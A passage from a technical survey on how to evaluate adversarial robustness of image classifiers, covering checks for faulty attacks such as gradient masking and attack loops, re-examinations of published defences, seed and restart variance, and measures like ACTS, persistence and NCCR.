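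Because the window is fixed at ten steps, it covers the whole of a ten-step attack, and D is 100% whenever the loss has improved at all. If a run never moves, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the run passes if the software counts the result as zero. FOSC also fails to detect this when the gradient vanishes, so the check for unavailable gradients has to come first. A low D can mean either a good solution or a poor local minimum, since the loss levels off at both.

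For plain PGD with a fixed step size, Doldo and colleagues found an exact test for one way the attack can get stuck. If the attack returns to an image it has already visited, the gradient there is the same as before, so every later step will repeat. None of the images in the loop fooled the model the first time, so no further step can succeed. Most often the attack alternates between two points on the edge of the ball, because the gradient points outside the ball and the projection pulls the image back.

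Doldo and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps per image and stopped the attack whenever a loop appeared. This cut total steps by about 90% or more on eight of the twelve models, without changing the robust accuracy of any of the twelve. On two models it cut steps by less than 2%, because most of the unsuccessful runs used all 1,000 steps without entering a loop.

D would be zero once an attack had spent more than ten steps in a loop, so both tests would indicate that the run is over. The loop is stronger evidence because it proves that the run can't succeed, while D only estimates that further steps would add little. But the proof covers just one starting point and one step size, and it requires a deterministic model and an attack without momentum, so it doesn't apply to randomised defences or to APGD.

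### Attacks on a substitute and attacks without a budget

If part of a defence isn't differentiable, an evaluator may remove that part, attack the simplified model, and try the resulting images on the full one. This is a transfer attack, even if the evaluator thinks of it as white-box. The transfer-failure indicator is positive if an image fools the simplified model but not the full one. The fix is an adaptive attack, which accounts for every part of the defence. Nobody has a general way to automate this, because the attack depends on how the defence works.

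A transfer failure occurs when an attack succeeds against a model with part of the defence removed, but the resulting examples do not fool the full defence. The removed part may have prevented the attack from finding adversarial examples, or it may have made the model more robust. Only an attack on the full defence can show which.

To check for the remaining indicator, unconstrained attack failure, the evaluator removes the budget and reruns the attack on ten images. Success is then always possible, because with no limit on the change the attack could turn an image into any other, including one the model assigns to another class. An attack that still fails has probably become stuck, for instance in a region where the loss is flat. The suggested fix is to change the loss.

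However, removing the budget doesn't necessarily let the attack go very far. In the pseudo-code, the unconstrained attack keeps the same step size and number of steps, so under ℓ∞ no pixel can change by more than the product of the two. The original attack on ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to behave differently, took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.03. This was already less than its budget of 0.031, so removing the budget made no difference. The unconstrained attack failed on three of the ten images, which Pintor and colleagues rightly attribute to the short run.

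Other researchers use similar tests with large or unlimited budgets. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that remove adversarial changes by compressing the image, ran 400-step PGD with a large ε. Every model except Hyperprior failed, and the paper attributes its apparent robustness to gradient masking. Mahmood and colleagues found that standard attacks on their convolutional networks didn't reach 100% success even with unlimited changes. They traced this to the rounding problem and overcame it with a different loss, which is good evidence that the attack was at fault.

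### Seven published defences re-examined

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to the evaluations of seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table lists the indicators that the original attacks triggered, and robust accuracy before and after the researchers repaired those attacks.

| Defence | Flags on the original attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
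| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| TWS, a detector of adversarial examples | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
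| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Some of the mistakes were simple. Against ensemble diversity, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 alone reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. The original attack on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (TWS) moved the image in proportion to the raw gradient, which was tiny, instead of using the gradient's sign. The attack was still improving on 74% of the images when it stopped.

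k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, was harder to repair. Small changes to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss surface is rough. PGD had thrown away a successful adversarial example on 23% of the images. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random variations of each input, kept the best image and used more steps. This reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%, but some images still triggered the indicators for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure. The remaining 9% may therefore still be too high.

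They also attacked two networks with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 0% for the undefended network and 48% for the adversarially trained one, and the indicators flagged neither evaluation. The 48% result matters more here because it shows that an attack can leave some images correctly classified without triggering the indicators.

This is good evidence that the indicators detect known faults, but weaker evidence about how they would perform on a new evaluation. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, and they set the two thresholds using the same models. Deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs, is the exception, since nobody had yet reported a flaw in its evaluation. The experiment included only two sound evaluations, too few for a useful estimate of how often the indicators raise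 false alarms.

Running a more sophisticated attack wasn't a reliable substitute for these checks. APGD broke ensemble diversity completely, but its results against defensive distillation and TWS depended on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, it left defensive distillation at 99% robust accuracy, while a loss based on the raw class scores reduced this to 0%. On TWS, cross-entropy worked better, reducing robust accuracy to 3%, compared with 68% for the other loss. In both cases, the indicator for unconstrained failure was positive for the unsuccessful version, so the unreliable result could be identified from the record.

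With small adjustments, the checks also work outside image classification. On MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, an existing attack had discarded successful examples for 12 of the 100 programs tested. The checks found no problems in an evaluation of an Android malware detector. That detector is a linear model, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the attack cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

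### Flags on six robust models

Pintor and colleagues tested six more image classifiers, five from RobustBench and one from its developers' repository. They attacked each with both versions of APGD at ε = 8/255. None of the first five indicators was positive, but unconstrained attack failure was positive for every model. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images for the RobustBench models, and on all ten for the sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues call all these evaluations unreliable.

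The result shows that APGD can fail on these models for reasons other than robustness. With no limit on the change, an image of another class was always available, but the attack didn't reach one. The robust accuracies came from the same algorithm, so some of the images counted as robust may have adversarial examples within the budget.

When an unconstrained attack fails, the constrained attack hasn't necessarily missed any adversarial examples. The unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to the small ball in which the evaluator measures robustness. Adversarial training uses altered images from inside that ball, so the loss needn't be easy to search outside it. If a model's loss is well-behaved inside the ball but flat beyond it, the constrained attack could measure robustness accurately even though the unconstrained attack failed.

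The rule is also strict for such a small sample. If an unconstrained attack had a 7% chance of failing harmlessly on each image, the rule would flag about half of all ten-image runs. An observed rate of two in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The attacks also differed, which could explain the difference in flags as easily as the differences between the models. The adversarially trained model with no flags was attacked using PGD with 100 steps of 0.03, enough to move any pixel across its whole range three times. The six flagged models were attacked using APGD, which normally sets its first step to 2ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. An unconstrained version has no ε, so it needs another rule for how far to move.

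Doldo and colleagues also tested one of the six models. Using PGD with up to 1,000 steps, they measured a robust accuracy of 62%, within three percentage points of the figure from RobustBench's combination of attacks. Pintor and colleagues had measured 59% and 55% with the two versions of APGD on 100 images. These similar results make a very large error less likely, particularly because RobustBench's combination includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, but all these attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

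The flags are therefore a good reason to try another loss or another kind of attack, but they don't justify dismissing the published accuracies. The model by Stutz and colleagues gives the strongest reason for suspicion, with ten failures out of ten and a robust accuracy of 90%. Defensive distillation had shown a similar pattern before the repaired attack broke it. A model with two failures and 47% robust accuracy gets the same flag, so the number of failures, which Pintor and colleagues report next to each flag, is more informative than the flag alone. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes a similar criticism of yes-or-no tests for gradient masking and proposes measuring how much masking there is.

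### When an evaluation passes every check

Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation with no flags doesn't prove a model robust. Their indicators cover only known failures, so a more powerful attack may still succeed, just as software that passes all its tests may still contain bugs.

An older checklist gives five warning signs of gradient masking, such as a single-step attack doing better than an iterative one, or an attack with an unlimited budget not reaching 100% success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that people had begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence against masking. They present a defence that passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) still reports that its defence passes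 all five items and treats this as evidence that the robustness is real. The defence's accuracy did fall to 0% in several settings as the budget grew, which rules out one kind of failure, but the attack may have missed adversarial examples at smaller budgets.

Some checks provide less information than their number suggests. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, allows a robustness claim only if the evaluation meets four conditions:

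- PGD with a budget 20 times the largest one under study fools the model.
- An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs doesn't reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The reported loss never falls as the budget grows.
- PGD reaches a higher loss than a random change.

All 50 evaluations passed, but each used only one image. The condition about growing budgets could hardly fail, because the reported curve carries every result from a smaller budget over to the larger ones. In the separate PGD runs behind the curves, the loss rose consistently with the budget in only 35 of 40 distinct cases. The paper keeps these separate results, which show that PGD did worse with a larger budget in the other five.

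*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing framework that uses FOSC to check for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. Of the configurations it flagged, 92% had masking and 8% were false alarms. These figures don't measure how many masked models the framework missed, which is the more serious error for someone relying on a clean result.

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann et al. (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended network so that any correct attack must break it. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed. An unconstrained attack also has a guaranteed solution, but it may have to move much further from the original image to find one.

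Even a sound run can be a poor guide to the model's robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each network was attacked on 3,000 images that it originally classified correctly. The average loss curves and gradient steadiness looked similar for the two adversarially trained networks, although their robust accuracies differed substantially.

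The number of steps before the first wrong prediction separated the networks more clearly. It depends directly on the predicted class, while a loss can rise a long way without the class changing. But an image classified correctly through all 20 steps has no first failure, so an average over the failures alone would leave out the images on which the network was most robust. The number also depends on the step size, because halving the step can double how many steps the same attack needs to reach the border between classes.

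## How results change with more steps, restarts and random seeds

An evaluator can also test an attack by rerunning it for longer or from another starting point. This works for any attack, including black-box attacks that never compute a gradient.

### Doubling the number of steps

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps, for at least a few inputs, and adding steps until the curve levels off. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the success rate rises. Pintor and colleagues' indicator for incomplete optimisation covers only the last ten steps of a run, so it would miss a search that stalls for 20 steps before making progress again. Doubling a 100-step run gives such a search another 100 steps to recover.

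An attack needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger or the step size is smaller. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect most white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries, and some white-box attacks have needed a million steps. Carlini and colleagues also argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so limited computing power is a poor reason for testing with a short attack.

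Anyone who doubles the number of steps should state whether they continued the old run or started a new one. Continuing can only add successes, as long as the program keeps the best image. A new run may take a different path from the first step onward. With MI-FGSM, for instance, doubling the planned number of steps halves the size of each step.

The same problem affects the score-based black-box attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if this brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink during the run, but more slowly when more queries are planned. A run planned for 20,000 queries therefore searches differently from one planned for 10,000, and it could fail on an image where the shorter run succeeded.

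A success rate can also level off because of how the attack works. SimBA, another black-box attack, adds changes in orthogonal directions, so it can't undo an earlier bad choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that its success rate stopped rising once its changes used up the ℓ₂ budget. On one ImageNet network, SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, while Square Attack failed on 7.1% with the same budget and query limit. SimBA would probably pass the doubling check here, even though many of the images it failed on had adversarial examples.

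Evaluators with little computing power sometimes cut the number of steps instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) tested a new final layer for robust networks using a single graphics card. Wang reduced AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40, dropped one of its four attacks as too weak to matter, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang used fewer steps because attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, and more steps rarely change the outcome for the other images. This fits Doldo and colleagues' results for PGD.

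Wang acknowledges that the 40-step attack misses some borderline images, and that the robust accuracies are about half a percentage point above RobustBench's. Wang considers the comparisons fair because every model faced the same settings, but they are fair only if the missing steps matter equally for every model. The new layer's output can jump when the image changes slightly, which makes gradient-based attacks harder, so 40 steps may be enough for the original networks but too few for the modified ones. The smallest reported gain on the CIFAR datasets, from 42.7% to 43.1%, is about ten images out of 2,500. Doubling the steps on a few hundred images, for both versions of a network, would show whether the shorter attack favoured one of them.

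### Agreement between runs

After one run levels off, another may still end with a different result, because the two can settle at different local maxima, only one of which fools the model. Two very short runs can agree because neither has made much progress. Runs can also level off and agree but all miss adversarial examples that exist, as when a vanishing gradient stops PGD at every attempt.

Restarts and random seeds both repeat the attack, but evaluators usually combine the results differently. With restarts, they count an image as broken if any run breaks it, because one adversarial example is enough to show that the model isn't robust on that image. The best result over restarts is therefore the right one for measuring a model, while the average over seeds estimates how well a single run of the attack will typically do. Comparing the best of ten restarts of one attack with the average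 over seeds of another would favour the first, even if the two attacks were identical.

Carlini and colleagues report that random starting points can reduce the size of the change needed by 10%, and that at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier research. If a single run breaks a given image with probability p, then r independent runs break it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

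If each independent run of an attack has a 5% chance of breaking an image, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 40% with ten runs and 99.4% with 100. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that the attack can't break the image. Even if each run had a 26% chance of success, ten runs would all fail about 5% of the time.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show how much restarts can matter. They used ℓ₂ perturbations to attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient masking hampers PGD in this setting. The table shows robust accuracy.

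| ℓ₂ budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

PGD was still improving between 10 and 100 runs, so ten restarts were too few. At a budget of 2.5, one run left 69.2% of the images correctly classified. If every image had been equally easy to break, ten runs would have left only about 2.5% (0.692¹⁰). They left 51.3%, so PGD must have had a much lower chance of success on some images than on others. At least 33.6% of the images stayed correctly classified through all 100 PGD runs even though a single run of Square Attack broke them, so the repeated PGD failures did not mean these images were robust.

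On another MNIST network, trained with a penalty on large class scores, 10,000 restarts of PGD lowered robust accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0%. One run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.6%. If accuracy keeps falling as restarts increase, a different kind of attack is also worth trying, particularly since more restarts leave fewer queries for longer runs.

Some papers repeat every attack they run, including competing ones. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* ran each attack five times on each image, with up to 96 combinations of settings. One of the defences it tested, logit pairing, had a claimed robust accuracy of 27.9%, which another group had already reduced to 0.6%.

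If the model itself makes random choices, these add to the differences between runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing those choices and checking that the attack succeeds, then gradually letting them vary again.

### Two studies of random seeds

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times with different seeds on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a standard ResNet-50. Under ℓ∞, the attack needed 72 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across seeds, while the next-best attack needed 129. Under ℓ₂, Square Attack failed on 0.6% of the images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, while the better of the two attacks it was compared with failed on 6.8%. The differences between seeds are much too small to explain these gaps.

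The paper repeated only Square Attack for this study, so we don't know how much the other attacks' results vary. Square Attack also doesn't lead on every measure. Under ℓ₂, it averaged 638 queries, more than SimBA's 582. Those averages cover only successful attacks, and Square Attack succeeded on more of the hard images. On images that all three attacks broke, it averaged 287 queries and SimBA averaged 563.

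The researchers also ran ten seeds on 1,000 MNIST images, using Mądry and colleagues' network. Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ was 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A stronger version of the attack, with 50 restarts, had given 88.25% on the full set of 10,000 images. Since restarts can't raise robust accuracy, the smaller set probably contained images that were easier to attack. At an accuracy near 87%, sampling 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, roughly ten times the standard deviation between seeds. A small deviation between seeds therefore shows that the attack is repeatable on those images, but the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on other images can be much larger.

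Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, tested a different kind of attack, BIA. They used only ImageNet images and an ImageNet model to train a generator, a network that turns an image into an adversarial example in one pass. They then used the generator against models trained for other tasks. A trained generator always produces the same output for the same image, so changing the seed means training a new one. They did this five times, and their averages for the basic version of BIA also include the original run, making six in total. The table shows the target models' accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

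| Target dataset | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.16% | 0.24 | 56.75–57.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.39% | 0.31 | 21.86–22.82% |
| STL-10, everyday objects | 69.76% | 0.26 | 69.45–70.06% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 90.25% | 0.29 | 89.78–90.48% |
| CUB-200-2011, birds | 52.55% | 0.69 | 51.48–53.27% |
| Stanford Cars | 69.55% | 1.39 | 68.13–71.91% |
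| FGVC Aircraft | 59.68% | 1.86 | 57.37–62.02% |
| ImageNet | 42.47% | 1.10 | 41.02–44.04% |

The deviation on aircraft was almost eight times that on CIFAR-10, although the same generators produced both results. A seed study on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the variation on another.

Variation of this size can change which attack looks better. Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of BIA. The first adds an attention module, and the second adds both this module and one that varies the images' brightness and contrast during training. On Stanford Cars, the second variant reduced accuracy to 56.93% on average, compared with 58.41% for the first. But if we pair each of the second variant's five runs with each of the first's five, the first does better in 4 of the 25 pairs, so someone who trained each variant only once could have reached the opposite conclusion.

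### Disagreement that an average hides

Two hypothetical attacks, P and Q, show why per-seed success rates aren't enough. Each attack runs with three seeds on the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken with seed 1 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Images broken with seed 2 | 1–6 | 1–3, 7–9 |
| Images broken with seed 3 | 1–7 | 1–4, 7, 8, 10 |
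| Success rates | 60%, 60%, 70% | 60%, 60%, 70% |
| Mean | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Standard deviation | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Images on which seeds disagree | 10% | 70% |
| Images broken by at least one seed | 70% | 100% |

The mean and standard deviation are identical, but P breaks nearly the same images every time, while the images Q breaks depend heavily on the seed. When the three runs are combined, the model's robust accuracy is 30% under P and 0% under Q. Q is therefore the better attack to restart, although a single run of either does equally well on average.

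An attack's overall success rate can look stable across seeds even when the seeds break different images. This problem gets worse with more images, because the differences tend to cancel out. Suppose that on each run an attack has an independent 50% chance of breaking each of 1,000 images. Its success rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across seeds, but any two runs would disagree on about half the images.

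A report should therefore give the number of seeds, the success rate for each seed, the standard deviation, and the share of images on which seeds disagree. The number of seeds matters because this share can grow but never shrink as seeds are added. The average disagreement between pairs of runs, which is 7% for P and 47% for Q, does not have this tendency to grow. Reports should also define any "±", because the standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the uncertainty of their mean.

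### Convergence time as a measure of the model

*A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS), which uses an attack's progress to measure the model instead of the attack. ACTS estimates how soon an attack will push a given image across the border between classes. A longer time means the model is more robust on that image.

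The model gives each class j a value yⱼ, and in this case the lowest value wins. If t is the predicted class, the prediction changes when some other class's value falls below yₜ. The attack supplies a perturbation δ, and the gradient of each yⱼ shows how fast that value changes in the direction of δ:

sⱼ = ⟨∇yⱼ, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖

ACTS = the smallest value of (yⱼ − yₜ) / (sₜ − sⱼ), over all classes j other than t

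Each fraction is a gap divided by the speed at which it closes. Suppose yₜ is 1 and rises at a speed of 2. Class A has a value of 3 and falls at a speed of 2, so its time is (3 − 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Class B has a value of 4 but falls at a speed of 8, so its time is (4 − 1) / (2 + 8) = 0.3. ACTS is the smaller time, 0.3, even though class A started closer. For an attack with several steps, Wang, Dong and colleagues average the speeds over the perturbations at each step.

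ACTS measures speeds as changes per unit of perturbation, so "time" here is the estimated size of the perturbation needed in the attack's direction, not a number of seconds or steps. The estimate assumes that the speeds stay constant, and DeepFool relies on a similar approximation. The estimate gets worse as the perturbation grows and the surface curves.

The researchers tested ACTS on three ImageNet networks, using the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD. The perturbation budgets were tiny, from 0.1/255 to 0.3/255, and the two iterative attacks took three steps. The attacks usually succeeded on images with low ACTS scores. The score distributions for images where the attacks succeeded and images where they failed overlapped by 1.3% to 10.9%, where zero would mean perfect separation.

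ACTS was also compared with CLEVER, a score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change by sampling gradients around the image, without using an attack. On 1,000 images, CLEVER's overlap was between 7.5% and 19.1%, higher than that of ACTS in every test. CLEVER took 196 to 331 seconds per image, while ACTS took at most 0.13 seconds.

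The comparison with CLEVER favours ACTS, because the test was to predict the success of the attack that supplied ACTS's direction. CLEVER isn't designed to predict the success of any particular attack. ACTS's speed advantage is also less useful than it looks, since running a three-step attack takes about as much compute as calculating its ACTS.

The dependence on the attack is a bigger problem when ACTS is used to measure robustness. If no gap is closing, ACTS takes a preset maximum value. This only means that the attack's direction doesn't seem to lead to an error, though Wang, Dong and colleagues interpret it as meaning that a successful attack is impossible. A badly chosen direction can therefore give a vulnerable image the maximum robustness score. Gradient masking can also inflate the score by making the estimated speeds too small.

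The attack succeeded on some images at a smaller budget but failed on them at a larger one. This happened to at most ten images in any comparison, and the researchers suggest that it casts doubt on lower bounds as a measure of robustness. A simpler explanation is that the attack missed adversarial examples that existed, since the larger budget also allows the smaller change that had worked. This can happen when a longer step jumps over a narrow region of adversarial examples.

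The average scores also conflict with the accuracy results. VGG16 had the highest average ACTS, 4.46, against 3.05 for InceptionV3 and 2.56 for ResNet50. CLEVER ranked the networks in the same order, which the researchers take as support for ACTS. Yet VGG16 had the lowest accuracy under all three attacks at every budget. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because under PGD at 0.3/255 it also kept the smallest share of its originally correct predictions, 31%, against 35% for ResNet50 and 47% for InceptionV3. The conflict may arise because a few very high scores can raise the average, while accuracy at a tiny budget depends on how many images have very low scores.

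## Measuring the finished adversarial example: stability and visible change

A success rate doesn't show whether the model would still give the wrong label after the image is saved to a file, or whether a person would notice the change.

### Does the wrong label survive?

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and ran the cropped photos through the model. They introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that return to the correct label after printing or some other transformation. The model still misclassified many of the photographed images, although the attacks did not account for the camera.

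Suppose an attack fools a model on 80 images. JPEG compression then returns 20 of them to the correct label and moves 10 others to a different wrong label. The destruction rate is 20/80, or 25%, but 30/80, or 37.5%, of the images have lost the label the attack gave them. The second figure matters more for a targeted attack.

Very small changes are especially fragile. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so saving an image can shift a value by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports very high destruction rates for DeepFool and another low-distortion attack because rounding erased their changes. Evaluators who care about attacks delivered as image files should therefore count successes after rounding.

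An attacker can also aim for stability. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks designed to withstand Gaussian noise, random changes drawn from a normal distribution. The images these attacks produced also withstood rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than images from ordinary attacks.

### Persistence under random noise

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turn stability into a number for a single image, natural or adversarial. Let C(x) be the class that the model gives to image x, and let x′ be a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. The image is (γ, σ)-stable if

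P[ C(x′) = C(x) ] ≥ γ

An image is (0.7, 0.1)-stable if at least 70% of copies with noise of 0.1 keep its label. Its γ-persistence is the largest noise level up to which it remains stable. Bell and colleagues mostly use γ = 0.7 and report that small changes to this value made little difference.

Stability is estimated by generating many noisy copies of the image and counting how many keep the label. Persistence is estimated by finding one noise level at which the image is stable and another at which it isn't, then repeatedly testing the midpoint. The number of copies limits the precision. With 100 copies, the estimate of a true share of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. This search also assumes that the share crosses 70% only once as the noise grows.

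The table shows average 0.7-persistence for some of their networks. The ImageNet rows use photographs of goldfinches.

| Network | Data | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, strongest regularisation | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | MNIST | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
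| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the larger networks, adversarial images lost their labels at much lower noise levels than natural images did, partly because many attacks stop soon after crossing the border between classes and leave the image near it. The high MNIST values also need careful interpretation, because noise of 0.79 is almost as large as the whole range from black to white. At that level, persistence depends on how the network labels noise as well as how it labels digits.

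For comparison, if the border were flat, the noise would move an image at distance d towards or away from it by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The image would stay on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.7 when σ is d/0.524, so the persistence is about 1.9d. Two images at equal distances on opposite sides of a flat border would therefore have the same persistence.

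Bell and colleagues, however, found that persistence dropped sharply around the class border when they moved in a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled as an indigo bunting, another bird. They infer that the border curves in favour of the natural image's class, so that noise easily moves an adversarial image out of its adversarial class. When they added noise to the adversarial image, the goldfinch label returned only briefly before other classes replaced it. Such an image could have low persistence and still count as surviving under the destruction rate.

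Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature directly on CIFAR-10. In ordinarily trained networks, borders near adversarial points tended to have negative curvature, which fits this explanation. Adversarial training made the borders flatter. But the researchers reject the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points, because they searched up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image and found the border only slightly further away than in the closest direction. Both results can hold because random noise puts only about 1.6% of its squared length into any 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions.

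### A stable example need not be a minimal one

The single-layer network is the exception in the table, since its adversarial images were far more persistent than its natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling such a network takes a change so large that the altered image is often more stable than a natural one.

Judging by their figures, the attack seems to have reached its high persistence by changing the images much more than it had to. The average change had an ℓ₂ length of about 7.8. This network is close to a linear classifier, so its borders are flat, and a persistence of 12.22 means that the average adversarial image is at least 6.4 inside the wrong class. Moving the image 6.4 back towards the original would keep the wrong label, so a change of about 1.4 should have been enough.

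An attack can also converge reliably and still produce an image with low persistence. Suppose the border is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the original image. A minimum-norm attack stops at 1.001 with every random seed, so it converges reliably and its result is almost minimal. But the image is only 0.001 past the border, so its 0.7-persistence is about 0.002. A fixed-budget attack that goes straight to a distance of 2 produces an image with a persistence of 1.9, almost a thousand times higher. The first attack is better for estimating the model's robustness, while the second is better if the image has to stay adversarial after it is printed.

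Persistence can't show whether a smaller adversarial change exists or how many images an attack failed on. As with average query counts, a fair comparison of two attacks would use only images on which both succeeded. For persistence, the two attacks' adversarial examples would also need to be at the same distance from the original image.

### Changes inside the network

Noise can change a network's internal response to an image considerably without changing the label it predicts. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) try to measure this with the neuron cover change rate. They record the outputs of the network's neurons for an image, add a small random change to the image, and measure how far the outputs move in the ℓ₂ norm. A high score means the network is sensitive to small changes in that image.

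NCCR takes its name from neuron coverage, an older measure of the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. NCCR as defined in the paper compares the outputs themselves instead of counting neurons. The paper gives no exact formula, and it's unclear whether or how the score adjusts for the size of the original outputs. A score based on raw changes would rise without any loss of robustness if one ReLU layer's weights and biases were multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights were divided by ten. Every prediction would stay the same, but the first layer's outputs would move ten times as far.

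Pu and colleagues compared three networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training. The ordinary networks had clearly higher NCCR and 0% accuracy under PGD, which shows that NCCR can separate very fragile networks from fairly robust ones. The two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies of 47.2% and 47.3%, so the test provides little evidence about whether NCCR can rank networks with smaller differences in robustness.

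They also used NCCR to detect adversarial inputs. The NCCR scores of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images overlapped, so they gave a small classifier a vector of changes for each image instead of a single score. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input above a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

On ImageNet, a detector trained on PGD examples scored 0.98 against PGD and 0.995 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Against JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot, it scored 0.92, while the best competing method scored 0.996. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower score to their noise, which spreads small changes over the whole image. In speaker recognition tests on two networks, with recordings of 251 people, NCCR scored between 0.94 and 0.997. A rival detector scored higher against the FAKEBOB attack, at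 about 0.98 compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for NCCR, but much lower against the others.

These results are strong against ordinary attacks, though an attacker who knows about the detector could search for examples that keep the neurons steady. Pu and colleagues also describe NCCR as efficient, but say they have yet to report its running time.

### Equal norms, different appearance

The norms treat an image as a list of numbers and don't account for where each pixel is. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 gives the same ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ whether the pixels are scattered through grass or form a square in a clear sky, even though the square is much easier to see.

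Image-quality measures, which engineers developed to judge compression and other processing, can take into account where in an image a change occurs. The structural similarity index (SSIM), for instance, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. *Hide and Seek* (2022) compares attacks using norms, three standard image measures and 17 additional ones.

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such measures predict which adversarial images a detector will catch. They ran ten attacks with 222 settings on a CIFAR-10 network and kept 18,062 images that fooled it. They then tried two detectors: MagNet, which checks how well a network trained on normal images can reconstruct the input, and Feature Squeezing, which checks whether simplifying the input changes the prediction.

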